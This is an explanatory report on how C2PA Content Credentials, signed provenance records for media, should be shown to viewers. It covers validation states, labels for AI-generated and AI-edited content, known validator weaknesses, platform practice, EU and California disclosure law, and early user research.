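# C2PA user experience guidance: how Content Credentials should be shown to viewers

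## What is the guidance, and what does it ask viewers to judge?

Content Credentials are signed records of how a photograph, video, sound recording or document was made and what happened to it afterwards. They are attached to the file they describe. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation, writes the technical standard for them. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part in C2PA. C2PA also publishes *User Experience Guidance for Implementers*, which covers how websites, apps and devices should show these records to people. An implementer is any company or publisher that builds Content Credentials into its product or site.

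### One photograph, three manifests

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, crops and brightens it in an editing program, and sends it to a newspaper, which publishes it online. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, uses the first step as its worked example. When the photographer takes the picture, the camera creates a manifest, which is a signed package of statements about the file. These statements, called assertions, contain details of the camera, a thumbnail of the image and some cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short number that software computes from a file's bytes. Altering the bytes alters the number, so a stored hash ties the manifest to this picture. The camera then signs the list of assertions with a private key, and other software can check the signature against a matching certificate. The signer is the organisation,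 product or device that holds the key.

In this case the signer is the camera, not the photographer, because C2PA's own list of recognised certificates has covered hardware and software rather than people since January 2024. Photographers who want their names in the manifest can add an identity statement under rules from another body, the Creator Assertions Working Group.

When the photographer opens the picture for editing, the camera's file becomes an ingredient, meaning an earlier file that went into the present one. The editing program checks the camera's manifest and stores the result. On export, it writes a second manifest, which has its own signature and includes assertions for the crop and the colour change. The newspaper's system then treats the edited file as an ingredient and adds a third manifest, which records that the system resized and published the picture. Ingredients don't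 have to form a single line like this. In a white paper answering common questions about the standard, C2PA (2025) also counts a clip inside a longer video and the prompt given to an image generator as ingredients.

The published picture now carries three manifests, but a reader's software can compare only the newest one's hashes with the downloaded file. The older two describe versions that the reader does not have. The software can still check their signatures, but the reader relies on the editing program's signed check to know whether the camera's picture was intact when it reached that program.

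### What a sound record establishes

If every signature and hash checks out, the reader knows that these signers vouched for these statements and that the file has not changed since the last of them signed it. These checks don't show whether someone staged the scene or whether the caption names the right city. A person typed the caption, and the signature proves only that it was in the package at signing. "Trusted" here means only that the signer's certificate traces back to a recognised list, so a camera can be a trusted signer even when the scene it records is staged.

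C2PA states in the white paper that Content Credentials give no verdict on whether provenance data are "true" and are not a cure-all for misinformation. But it also writes that where part of a file's history is missing, "the asset can still be trusted based on the signer". That wording is too strong, because a viewer in that case can rely only on the signer's account of the file, which does not establish that the file is trustworthy.

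Promoters of the standard have gone further than that, according to Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security analysis by a team mostly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with one co-author at the US National Security Agency. They separate provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents real events. They write that C2PA's advocates "have sometimes overstated what the technology delivers", so policymakers and the public may trust its signals too much. The example in their executive summary is a three-minute Adobe promotional video, which is weak evidence for a complaint about a whole coalition's advocates. The distinction between provenance and authenticity is hardly in dispute, though, since C2PA draws much the same one.

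The rest of Golaszewski and colleagues' analysis is more damaging because it concerns the narrow promise about signatures and unchanged files. They examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and several validators, the programs that check manifests. They found that nothing in the signed data refers to the trusted timestamp. An attacker can therefore swap one timestamp for another, and validators will display the new date. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stores GPS coordinates in a part of the file that the hash leaves out. The team changed the coordinates in one photograph, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without detecting the change.

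The Nikon case is the most relevant to what viewers see. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image, and in November 2025 Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit, another conforming validator, reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked. Records can also fail without an attacker. An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025, but the same file failed a year later.

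These demonstrations used chosen files, so they don't show how often people forge records in practice. They do show that a display's reliability depends on the validator behind it, so two sites could follow the guidance fully and still give readers opposite verdicts on the same picture. C2PA and Google adopted some of the team's suggestions in specification 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro, but the team writes that version 2.4 addresses none of its concerns.

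### Leaving the verdict to the viewer

In the 2.0 edition of the guidance, C2PA explained that its approach does not try to determine an asset's veracity for people but "enables users themselves to judge". In the 2.2 edition, C2PA tells implementers to avoid "definitive claims about an asset's authenticity" and to give viewers the information they need to decide how much to trust the asset. A reader looking at the newspaper photograph should therefore be able to see who signed the record and what they reported doing to the picture, then judge both.

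The 2.0 edition had a second aim that is in tension with the first. C2PA called it critical that viewers "develop trust in the system itself, over the individual data presented". A viewer who trusts the system may well take its icon as a verdict, the misreading that Golaszewski and colleagues fear. C2PA removed the sentence from the 2.2 edition but still wants interfaces to "visually reinforce trust signals".

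The guidance is written for four groups of users: consumers, creators, publishers and verifiers, whom C2PA also calls investigators. In the example, the newspaper's readers are consumers, the photographer is a creator and the newspaper is a publisher. A fact-checker who examines the file in detail would be a verifier. Because these groups want very different amounts of detail, C2PA recommends four levels of disclosure, from a small indicator to a forensic view.

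C2PA's User Experience Task Force, which C2PA (2024) listed on a slide shown to a web standards group, presumably wrote the guidance. The text refers only to "the team authoring the UX recommendations", which acknowledges its limitations and potential biases and describes the document as evolving.

The guidance consists of "recommendations, not mandates", although some are worded as requirements. For example, implementers "must" let people opt in to any feature that records personally identifiable information. C2PA sets no penalty for ignoring these requirements. It has more control over the icon, a pin shape containing the letters "cr", because it owns the trademark, and it tells implementers not to alter the design.

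### What the conformance programme tests

C2PA certifies products through a conformance programme that began in June 2025. The programme covers the tools that create Content Credentials, the validators that read them, and the authorities that issue signing certificates. C2PA holds them to the technical specification, a certificate policy and a set of security requirements. *C2PA conformance program*, a Content Authenticity Initiative page for developers, explains that a conforming validator must produce correct validation results, but it doesn't mention how a product should present those results to viewers. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, from SSL.com, which sells the certificates, describes legal, technical and security evaluations but no design review.

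The specification has a short chapter on user experience, but its only firm requirement is that interfaces "shall be informed by the context of the asset", which is too general to test. The rest of the chapter describes the four levels and refers implementers to the separate guidance. So a product can apparently be listed as conforming even if it displays Content Credentials badly.

Even within its technical scope, the programme has relied on applicants' own claims. Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025) summarises a May 2025 talk by Scott Perry, who brought the programme's governance model to C2PA. He said companies would at first assert their own compliance, because C2PA had no mechanism yet for checking it, and independent attestation would come later. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, applicants send in diagrams and documentation and answer questions from programme staff.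 In 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification still rested largely on self-reporting, with no examination of a product's functionality or source code and no security requirements for validators.

### From public draft to version 2.2

C2PA numbers each edition of the guidance after the specification it accompanies, and the dates here are those of the specifications. A public draft, C2PA's *UX Recommendations*, already had the four levels, along with notes marked "TODO". In the 1.0 edition (December 2021), C2PA marked individual items as validated or experimental. In the 1.1 edition (September 2022), "Content Credentials" was still a working title, and C2PA used an "information seal" as a placeholder icon. By version 1.4 (November 2023), C2PA required implementers to use the name "Content Credentials".

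Version 2.0 (January 2024) was long and prescriptive. C2PA added a chapter on labels for AI-generated and AI-edited content and included forty figures. It also provided a table recommending a label for each of sixteen kinds of action, so that a viewer would read "Imported" where the manifest had the code "c2pa.placed".

C2PA rewrote the guidance in version 2.2 (May 2025). It kept only one figure, the icon, and replaced the table with general advice to use simple labels, followed by three examples. It let implementers choose a different icon, or plain text, as the first indicator. It also added advice on helping viewers tell what a device recorded from what a person typed in. C2PA does not explain the change of approach in the document.

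A looser text is easier to fit into an existing app, but two sites can both follow it and look quite different. In version 2.0, C2PA had insisted that people should not have to learn new terms in each new place. The current text also does not restore the markings from version 1.0, so an implementer cannot tell which recommendations C2PA has tested on viewers and which are its designers' best guess.

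Version 2.2 appears to be the current edition of the guidance. C2PA released specification 2.3 in December 2025 and 2.4 in April 2026, apparently without a new edition of the guidance for either. C2PA does not appear to have withdrawn the document. Its implementation guidance for 2.3 refers readers to a separate document for user experience, and *Due Diligence Actions*, from the 2.4 set, still lists user experience guidance among C2PA's protections against accidental disclosure of information.

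### The 2026 deployment guidance

The newer advice on display comes from C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), which the coalition released on 8 July 2026. It is a brief non-technical introduction for businesses, governments and other organisations that want to adopt the standard. It reports that by 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed conformance, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue.

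C2PA tells buyers that a place on the list is an "independent signal" of a correct implementation, but this is hard to reconcile with the self-reporting that Golaszewski and colleagues describe. It also advises buyers to have vendors show how a tool's interface indicates AI-generated or AI-modified content, which is sensible because certification seems not to cover the interface.

C2PA also recommends caution towards any file whose Content Credentials are missing or invalid, which is harder advice to apply. It says credentials may be missing for ordinary reasons, either because the file came from a tool that does not support the standard or because a program later removed them. Because so few certified products are in circulation, missing credentials are weak grounds for suspicion.

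For public websites, C2PA suggests showing the Content Credentials icon with AI-generated images and letting visitors click through to the provenance record. It also says publishers should put a plain-language note near AI-generated or modified content to explain what Content Credentials are and what the icon means, because most members of the public "will not be familiar with the standard yet".

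## What should a viewer see at each level, and when the record is broken?

In version 2.2 of C2PA's guidance, each of the four levels leads to the next. The table applies the levels to the newspaper photograph, using invented names and wording.

| Level | Intended user | What the newspaper's photograph would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone who sees the picture | The "cr" pin next to the caption |
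| 2 | Typical readers | "Content Credentials. Signed by Daily Courier, 14 March 2026, 09:40. Taken with a camera. Cropped and colour-adjusted in EditorSuite." |
| 3 | Readers who want the full history | Three entries with thumbnails: Daily Courier (resized, published), EditorSuite (cropped, colour adjustments, caption entered by the photographer) and the camera (time and place recorded by the device) |
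| 4 | Journalists, forensic experts, legal teams | Everything in all three manifests, including certificates, hashes and result codes such as "assertion.dataHash.match" |

Level 1 shows only that a record exists and whether it passed its checks. C2PA wants people to see the icon often enough to get used to it, but not to be distracted from the picture. When all the checks succeed, the site should not add a tick, because the icon alone should indicate a valid manifest. Some platforms may also put a source disclosure here, such as a statement that an AI tool made the picture. Clicking the icon on a computer might open the level 2 summary in a small box, while on a phone the summary might slide up from the bottom of the screen.

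The level 2 summary gives the signer, how the file originated, any source disclosure and, if there is one, a trusted timestamp (a date signed by an outside time-stamping service). C2PA calls this summary a "confidence signal", which fits badly with its advice to leave the judgement to the viewer. At level 3, viewers can follow each ingredient and filter the history by action, date or the people and organisations involved. Level 4 is usually a separate tool. C2PA calls smooth movement between levels essential, but it doesn't describe how someone at level 3 would find a level 4 tool.

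### Changes to the summary and the icon

In version 2.0, C2PA allowed a level 2 summary of a single manifest, while admitting that it might not represent the complete history. In the example, a summary of the newspaper's manifest alone would leave out the crop. In version 2.2, C2PA instead asks implementers to consider summarising the key statements from the whole history, so that earlier edits and errors stay visible.

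C2PA has loosened its rules for the icon. In version 2.0, it let sites show the icon, the name "Content Credentials" or both at level 1. The icon is now only the recommended default, and the alternatives include a help symbol, a menu icon and a "learn more" link. Viewers can't tell from a generic "i" that a record has passed its checks.

C2PA reversed its advice on where to place the Content Credentials icon, though both times it was guarding against forgers who paint a fake icon into the picture. In version 2.0, it called an icon that partly overlaps the picture the "most robust option" against this, presumably because a painted icon can't extend past the picture's edge. In version 2.2, it tells implementers not to place the icon directly on top of content, to avoid spoofing. If genuine icons never appear on pictures, viewers have a reason to doubt one that does.

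Yet one example of consistent placement in the same passage of version 2.2 is an overlay that appears when the cursor hovers over the picture. C2PA doesn't say whether this is an exception. It could be a sensible one, since a pin painted into the picture can't appear and disappear with the cursor.

### Recorded by a device or entered by a person

At levels 2 and 3, C2PA wants displays to separate statements a signer created from those it gathered elsewhere. It suggests labels such as "Recorded by the capture device" and "Entered by the creator". In the example, the camera recorded the shutter setting and the editing program recorded the crop, but the photographer typed the caption. A location could need either label, depending on whether the camera wrote and signed the coordinates or the photographer added the place afterwards.

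Under version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification, validators check gathered statements the same way as created ones, so without labels a typed caption (gathered) looks as reliable as a recorded shutter speed (created).

In the Pixel photograph that Golaszewski and colleagues altered, the coordinates sat outside the part of the file that the hash covers, so they fail C2PA's test for a recorded statement. A site that labelled them "Recorded by the capture device" would be vouching for a location that anyone could have changed. Under the specification, validators report when a hash leaves out extra parts of a file, but as an informational code rather than a failure. C2PA gives no advice on whether viewers should see that code.

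### Well-formed, valid and trusted

C2PA defines three states for a manifest in the specification, and each includes the one before:

- A well-formed manifest follows the specification's rules, including those for its assertions and ingredients.
- A valid manifest is well-formed, its signature checks out, and nobody has changed it since signing. The signer's certificate was also in date and not revoked.
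- A trusted manifest is valid, and the signer's certificate traces back to a list that the validator accepts.

A site needs no extra message when a manifest is trusted, but if the manifest fails at any stage, C2PA requires implementers to explain how the failure affects the record's reliability.

If the newspaper's certificate comes from a list that the reader's software doesn't support, the manifest is valid but not trusted. C2PA suggests showing the record with a warning such as "The identity of the signer can't be verified", perhaps with a yellow or red badge at level 1. Version 2.0 of the guidance ruled out showing any earlier data in this case. C2PA defined the three states only in specification 2.1 (September 2024), after the 2.0 guidance, which may explain why the earlier advice had no intermediate option. The new approach is fairer to a small publisher with an unfamiliar certificate,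 but it also lets a forger with a home-made certificate get a record displayed, so it matters a great deal whether readers notice the warning.

The specification is inconsistent about whether a manifest can be valid but not trusted. Its definitions allow this, but under its step-by-step procedure a validator rejects the claim (the signed list of assertions) when it can't trace the certificate, before it has checked the signature. Read literally, the procedure means no untrusted manifest could count as valid. The c2pa Rust library does distinguish the two. Its documentation on docs.rs lists "Invalid", "Valid" and "Trusted" as the possible results. There is no separate result for a manifest that is well-formed but not valid, so a product built on the library would have to read the individual error codes to choose the right message.

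An expired certificate can put Content Credentials in the missing state. If a manifest has a trusted timestamp, the validator checks whether the certificate was in date when the manifest was signed. Without a trusted timestamp, it checks against the current date, so an untouched photograph can pass one day and fail the next. C2PA suggests warning viewers about a missing timestamp before the certificate expires, and showing the error at levels 1 to 3 after it expires.

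When a manifest isn't well-formed, C2PA recommends hiding the record or replacing it with a message that the credentials have a problem and can't be viewed. It also asks for such errors to appear at all levels, which a site can't do if it hides the record. The message is the better choice, because hiding a damaged record makes it look as if there were no record.

### One unrecorded edit

If someone downloads the published photograph, retouches it in a program that doesn't support the standard, and posts it again, the program may strip out the record, and viewers will then see no icon. A site might still recover the record if the newspaper kept a copy of it online and the picture contains an invisible watermark that points to that copy. In that case, C2PA wants level 3 to explain how the site found the record.

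If the program leaves the record in the file, the site would show it with warnings under the guidance. Level 1 would show the pin with a warning badge, and level 2 would explain the problem above the summary. Level 3 would still list the newspaper, the editing program and the camera, under a message such as "These Content Credentials contain incomplete provenance." At level 4, an investigator would find the code "assertion.dataHash.mismatch".

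But this advice conflicts with the rest of the guidance. C2PA treats the unrecorded edit as a problem with the signature in a manifest that remains well-formed. Retouching changes the picture's bytes but not the signed statements, so the signature is still valid, but the stored hash no longer matches the file. In the same chapter, C2PA defines a well-formed manifest as one whose link to the file is intact, and it lists a failure of that link among the reasons to hide a record. C2PA therefore recommends both showing a warning and hiding the record for the same edit.

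The specification avoids most of this confusion by defining a separate state for the file. C2PA calls a file a "valid asset" only if its active manifest, the newest one, is valid and nobody has since changed the parts that the hash covers. So the retouched photograph can carry a valid or even trusted manifest without being a valid asset. Elsewhere, the specification requires a validator that finds a mismatch to reject the manifest, because it can't tell whether someone changed the picture or attached the wrong record.

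C2PA says software should not display data from a file that isn't a valid asset. If it does, it must warn viewers that the file is not valid and that they should not attribute the data to the signer. The message about "incomplete provenance" gives neither warning. A site could give both with something like "This picture does not match its Content Credentials. Do not attribute this information to the Daily Courier."

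The milder message may reflect how common harmless edits are. C2PA expects unrecorded changes to occur often until more programs support the standard, and viewers would soon ignore a stern warning if it appeared on every brightened photograph. However, a hash check fails the same way whether someone brightened the sky or replaced a face, so the word "incomplete", which is fair for a brightened sky, can also appear on a photograph with a replaced face, where it is dangerously weak.

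The wording works better when the unrecorded edit happens earlier, between the camera and EditorSuite. EditorSuite would record the mismatch and sign its own manifest for the file as it was at that point. The published photograph would match the newspaper's manifest, and only the camera's entry would have an error. In this case the history really is incomplete, and C2PA wants viewers to be able to see which manifests the error affects and which remain valid.

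### Streaming video

A streaming player receives a video in short segments and checks each one as it arrives. It can check the manifest when the page loads, but it can't yet report that the whole video has passed. The same segment may pass at one picture quality and fail at another, so C2PA wants displays to make clear that a result applies to one viewing rather than to the video itself. If a viewer skips a section, the player should leave that section's status unknown without drawing attention to it. The level 1 indicator should be inside the player, where it can fade during playback. Version 2.0 of the guidance recommended pausing the video when a segment failed, because people often listen without watching. Version 2.2 no longer includes that advice, so a viewer who has looked away could miss the failure. Version 2.2 also has no specific advice for live broadcasts, which C2PA added to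 the standard only in specification 2.3.

### Which results are reliable enough to show?

Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, take a stricter view of what the public should see. Their study comes from Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA. They assume favourable conditions, in which a secure online service creates and signs a file, adds an invisible watermark, and stores a fingerprint, which is a code computed from the content that still matches after small changes to the file. Either the watermark or the fingerprint can be used to find a stored copy of the manifest.

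The team then found 60 combinations of results that could arise from attacks and errors. Twenty of them give high confidence, either because the file carries a manifest that passes every check, including the hash, or because its watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. The team worked these combinations out on paper, so the counts don't show how often each result occurs. The team expects most files to have no provenance to confirm until the standard is more common.

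Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave weaker ones to forensic investigators. They say any site that does show weaker results should clearly distinguish them. A site following the main recommendation would show the retouched photograph without its record, which matches the specification's default but not the guidance's example. That seems safer for a social media feed, where a reader may never go beyond level 1. But the team acknowledges that as Content Credentials spread, people may start to distrust genuine pictures without them, such as a bystander's footage of human rights abuses. Tools might then need to explain that they can't confirm where a file came from.

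Even the untouched news photograph may not meet the standard of Young and colleagues, who conclude that a conventional camera working offline can't support high-confidence results unless secure hardware protects the signing process. They would still show the photograph's validated record, but they want displays to discourage overreliance when the signer's certificate has a low security level. The C2PA guidance has no equivalent warning, so a trusted manifest from a poorly protected camera gets the same plain icon as one from a secure online service.

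They also describe an attack that relies on a truthful record. The attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, and the tool signs a manifest that accurately reports the edit. A site that shows only a short AI label then makes the real photograph look fake. If the site also shows a thumbnail of the original and marks where the edit is, viewers can see how little changed.

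### LinkedIn and YouTube

Young and colleagues report that platforms have taken "vastly different approaches" to displaying Content Credentials. LinkedIn announced in May 2024 that it would put the "cr" icon on images and videos with Content Credentials, and that members could click it for details of the source. This is close to the guidance's first two levels, although since version 2.2 C2PA has advised against putting an icon on the picture itself. YouTube's display, introduced in October 2024, puts the words "Captured with a camera" in a video's expanded description. Viewers have to open the description to see them, so someone who only watches the video gets no level 1 signal.

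## How should AI-generated and AI-edited content be indicated?

YouTube's line "Captured with a camera" is a simple source disclosure. AI disclosures are harder to word because an AI tool can create a whole picture, remove a person from a real one or just sharpen it. C2PA has reversed part of its advice on AI disclosures.

### The codes behind a disclosure

A site can derive a source disclosure from the digital source type, a machine-readable code that a tool attaches to an action in the manifest. The codes come from the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for news media. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper for developers released on 30 July, gives three codes for generative AI:

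- "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that a model created the whole file, without existing media as its main input.
- "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that a generative model added to, corrected or enhanced the file.
- "compositeSynthetic" means that the file combines several elements, at least one of them from generative AI.

The two composite codes overlap. A photograph with an AI-generated car pasted into it seems to fit both.

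A display also needs the first action in the manifest, which is either "created" or "opened". A text-to-image tool records "created" because it makes a new file. A tool that changes an existing file records "opened" and then lists its edits.

Software that read only the source type would mislabel some of the white paper's own examples. In one, an AI tool enhances an existing file, and in another, someone places an AI-generated picture inside an existing one. C2PA gives both actions the code "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", the same code it uses for a picture generated from scratch. C2PA defines the code as describing a file that a model created entirely, which doesn't fit either example. The code makes sense only as a description of what the action contributed. It therefore supports the label "AI-generated" when the action is "created", but not when the action is "opened".

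A display that reads only the newest manifest could also make the opposite mistake and present a synthetic picture as human work. If a person retouches an AI-generated picture, the new manifest records an "opened" action followed by an edit with the code "humanEdits", and the AI code appears only in the ingredient's manifest. If the ingredient has no manifest, the editing tool can attach a source type to the ingredient, but the viewer then has only the claim of the new manifest's signer to rely on.

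In *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026), the post announcing its white paper, C2PA stresses that one file can distinguish a human original from a later AI edit. The file's record can do this if tools choose their codes consistently. But the white paper's guidance is optional, and C2PA itself uses a composite code for one AI edit and "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" for another. A newer assertion can record which AI model was used and how much a human guided it, but not how much of the picture changed.

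### The labels in version 2.0

In version 2.0 of the guidance, C2PA recommended disclosing any use of generative AI in producing content. It offered three labels, each with a longer explanation for level 2.

| Label | Source type and action in the record | Explanation for viewers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | trainedAlgorithmicMedia; created | AI generated the whole file |
| AI-generated | trainedAlgorithmicMedia; created and opened, with another file as input | AI generated the whole file, using the style or elements of a reference file |
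| AI-edited | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia; placed or deleted | The file contains AI-generated content, but AI did not generate all of it |
| AI-edited | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia; dubbed | AI adjusted lip movements and changed spoken words |
| Camera-captured | digitalCapture; no action specified | A camera or other recording device captured the file from a real-life source |

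Under C2PA's guidance, a site would show one label at a time, as plain text in the second line of the level 1 indicator. If the newest manifest was invalid, a warning about that took precedence over the label. C2PA wanted every label to be the same colour, because red and green would look like a traffic light and imply that some sources were better than others. It also told implementers not to suggest whether AI had changed the meaning of the content.

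C2PA considered a label for AI enhancements but rejected it, concluding that people would see it so often that it would lose its significance. C2PA also reserved "Camera-captured" for pictures with no alterations, while conceding that many cameras adjust pictures with their own software and that most such adjustments would count as AI enhancements. An ordinary phone photograph could therefore end up with no label. C2PA drew no clear line between an enhancement, which needed no label, and an edit, which did.

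### The reversal in version 2.2

C2PA dropped the table in version 2.2. It still accepts that people want to know whether content came from an AI tool or a camera, but it objects to vague statements about edits. It criticises "Made with AI" because the phrase doesn't distinguish a fully generated picture from a partly edited one, and can cause distrust when a creator used AI only on small details. C2PA now discourages mentioning AI editing or enhancement "without additional verifiable context of how AI impacted the content".

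The white paper doesn't define "verifiable context", but it describes a remedy called the region of interest, which marks the part of a file that an edit affected. The region can be a rectangle, circle or polygon in a picture, a stretch of time or a single track in a recording, or a run of paragraphs in a document. Tools can combine these, and one example marks a speaker's face that AI replaced between 32.5 and 47 seconds into a video. A site could outline the region on a picture or shade the affected part of a video's timeline.

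C2PA uses a crop to illustrate why edited regions need to be marked, since viewers can't tell from the word "cropped" whether the crop changed the picture's meaning. A crop is a poor example, because the missing part lies outside the published picture, where no outline can mark it. Marking regions works much better for replaced faces and inserted objects.

The signature on a region verifies only that the editing tool reported that region, not that the tool changed nothing else. C2PA recommends that tools record regions when they can do so precisely, but lets them omit regions otherwise. Combined with the display advice, this perversely weakens the case for telling viewers about an AI edit when the tool records less about it.

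### One object removed by AI

In an example close to one in the white paper, the newspaper's photographer uses an AI feature in EditorSuite to remove a tree from the background. The camera's manifest lists the action "created" with the code "digitalCapture". EditorSuite's manifest lists "opened", then "edited" with the code "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia", a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels, and a note that the original content was a tree. The newspaper's manifest has no AI code.

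Under version 2.0, the site would show "AI-edited" beside the pin. At level 2 it would explain that the picture contains AI-generated content but is not completely AI-generated. Readers would learn that AI had changed something, but not what. (Software that followed the table literally might show nothing, since the table pairs this code with "placed" or "deleted" rather than "edited". C2PA did present the table as a set of examples.)

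Under version 2.2, the site could show the plain pin at level 1. Level 2 might read "Taken with a camera. Tree removed from the background with AI in EditorSuite." Level 3 could outline the rectangle.

The newspaper resized the picture after the edit, so the rectangle's pixel coordinates no longer match it. C2PA prefers percentages for files that may be scaled later, but percentages go wrong if someone crops the picture. Drawing the outline on a thumbnail of EditorSuite's version would be safer. That thumbnail would show the background AI painted in but not the original, so the site should put the camera's thumbnail next to it.

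Suppose the photographer had instead removed a gun from a man's hand. The source type and the action would be the same as for the tree, so software couldn't determine from the source type alone which edit matters. Only the written note and the camera's thumbnail would show the difference, and the note may be missing or vague.

### Should readers see the edit without clicking?

The argument for C2PA's newer advice rests on the tree example. An "AI-edited" label beside a truthful photograph can lead readers to dismiss it, and photographers who expect that reaction have a reason to avoid tools that record their edits. The label also helps anyone who wants to discredit a real picture by making a trivial AI edit to it, an attack that Young and colleagues describe.

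The gun example shows the problem with disclosing an AI edit only at level 2. A reader who doesn't click sees the same pin on the altered photograph as on an untouched one. The pin correctly indicates a valid record, but the reader misses the one entry that matters. C2PA's rule against judging whether AI changed the meaning makes this harder to fix, because it gives a site no basis for treating the gun edit differently from the tree edit.

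A short, specific statement at level 1, such as "Object removed with AI", would avoid the worst of both problems. Version 2.2 allows text there, and the outline and thumbnails behind it would supply the context C2PA asks for. For news photographs, this seems better than a bare label or no label. It is less practical in a social media feed, where a picture may have a dozen small AI edits and somebody has to choose which one to mention.

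### When a creator withholds the edit history

Creators can choose not to record their edits. C2PA accepts that some want to keep their working methods private, but recommends that tools warn them that gaps in the record may reduce viewers' trust, especially in journalism.

In version 2.0, C2PA wrote that disclosure of generative AI "may" have to override the creator's preference, and left the decision to the signer. Version 2.2 is firmer at first, making AI disclosure an unqualified exception to that preference, but it then lets the implementer, such as a company that builds an editing program, decide when AI transparency should prevail.

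The exception also fits badly with the advice on displaying credentials. If the photographer opts out and EditorSuite keeps only the AI code, the region and the note about the tree may be lost, leaving just the fact that AI edited the picture. C2PA discourages sites from showing such a bare disclosure.

### Meta's change of label

Meta had trouble labeling lightly edited photos before C2PA rewrote its guidance. In 2024 it began labeling posts "Made with AI" if their metadata indicated the use of AI, and photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July. In September it moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited, but kept it visible on content that AI had generated.

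"AI info" is less misleading than "Made with AI" mainly because it is a weaker claim. Placing the label in a menu protects a photographer who used AI to remove a tree, but it also hides the label when someone used AI to remove a gun.

Meta's latest reported changes concern advertising. In its guide *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, Billo reports that ads made with Meta's own AI tools have an "AI info" label in a panel called "About this ad", and that Meta has used C2PA data since June 2026 to detect the use of other companies' AI tools. Billo supplies advertisers with videos by human creators, so it has a commercial interest in making AI labels look troublesome, but its description of the label's location is consistent with Meta's earlier move.

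### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in machine-readable form. Content Credentials are one way to do this. The article also requires deployers, the organisations and professionals who use such systems, to visibly disclose deep fakes. The Act defines a deep fake as an AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, recording or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

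According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirement, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines of 20 July, people must be able to perceive a disclosure without special tools or "dedicated actions", no later than their first exposure to the content. Machine-readable marks and information under layers of menus don't satisfy this duty. A plain "cr" pin with the AI disclosure at level 2 would therefore not be enough for a deep fake. C2PA's guidance does allow source disclosures at level 1 where laws may require them.

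Whether the newspaper's photograph counts as a deep fake depends on what the edit changed. The European Commission says that some background changes, such as removing a passer-by, may be too minor to count. It is stricter about journalistic images, where substantial AI editing of the background may affect how people judge the picture's authenticity. The tree edit would probably need no label, but the gun edit almost certainly would. The marking duty has a similar threshold. It exempts minor colour correction and the removal of dust spots, but not the removal of objects or people if that changes the meaning.

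EU law thus requires a judgement about meaning that C2PA tells implementers to avoid. The newspaper's editors would have to make that judgement themselves, because they can't derive it from any source type.

The duty also leaves out much of what people see on social media. Individuals who make deep fakes for purely personal purposes don't have to label them, even if they post them publicly. A site also does not become a deployer merely by showing labelled content. Artists and satirists must still disclose deep fakes in their work, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil it.

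The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, includes an optional EU icon in three variants that deployers can use as a label. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* describes a basic icon and others that distinguish fully generated content from partly modified content. In the Commission's user tests, people recognised the basic icon better when a word such as "modified" accompanied it.

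The EU offers a ready-made icon for partial AI modification, similar to the "AI-edited" label that C2PA abandoned. Deployers can be more specific by adding words to the basic icon. The law firm Philip Lee gives the example of a deep fake video with "voices generated with" in front of it. That label is nearly as short as "AI-edited" and tells viewers which part of the video is AI-generated.

### What California requires

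California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) has also applied since 2 August 2026, but it lets users decide whether to include a visible label. It covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must offer the visible label, embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems create or alter, and supply a free detection tool.

An amendment, AB 853, will require large online platforms to detect provenance data that follow a widely adopted standard and to let users inspect the data, starting on 1 January 2027. Platforms must also show users when the data reliably indicate that AI generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera captured it. The word "substantially" again raises the question of which edits matter. A clearly visible pin that opens a good summary might meet this duty, but it would not be enough for a deep fake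 that a company published in the EU.

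## How do audiences interpret provenance displays?

A visible pin and a good summary help only if readers notice them and understand what they certify. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of C2PA's own design. Two of the five authors worked for Adobe and one for the BBC, and C2PA funded the research. The results were awkward for C2PA, so the funding is less of a worry than it might be.

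### A sound record and a true picture

The team built a mock Twitter feed and recruited 595 people in the US and UK. Each participant saw nine posts, seven with images and two with videos. For each post, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the image or video to give reliable information and how far they agreed with a claim about it. They then rated the same posts again, this time with an icon in the corner of each image or video that opened a history of two or three manifests.

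The provenance history helped people recognize the deception in composites, which in this study were pictures assembled from several sources to mislead. Trust fell by 0.75 points for composites on lifestyle topics and by 0.65 points for those on national topics. Agreement with the false claim about the lifestyle composite dropped from 3.09 to 2.17, where 1 was the correct answer.

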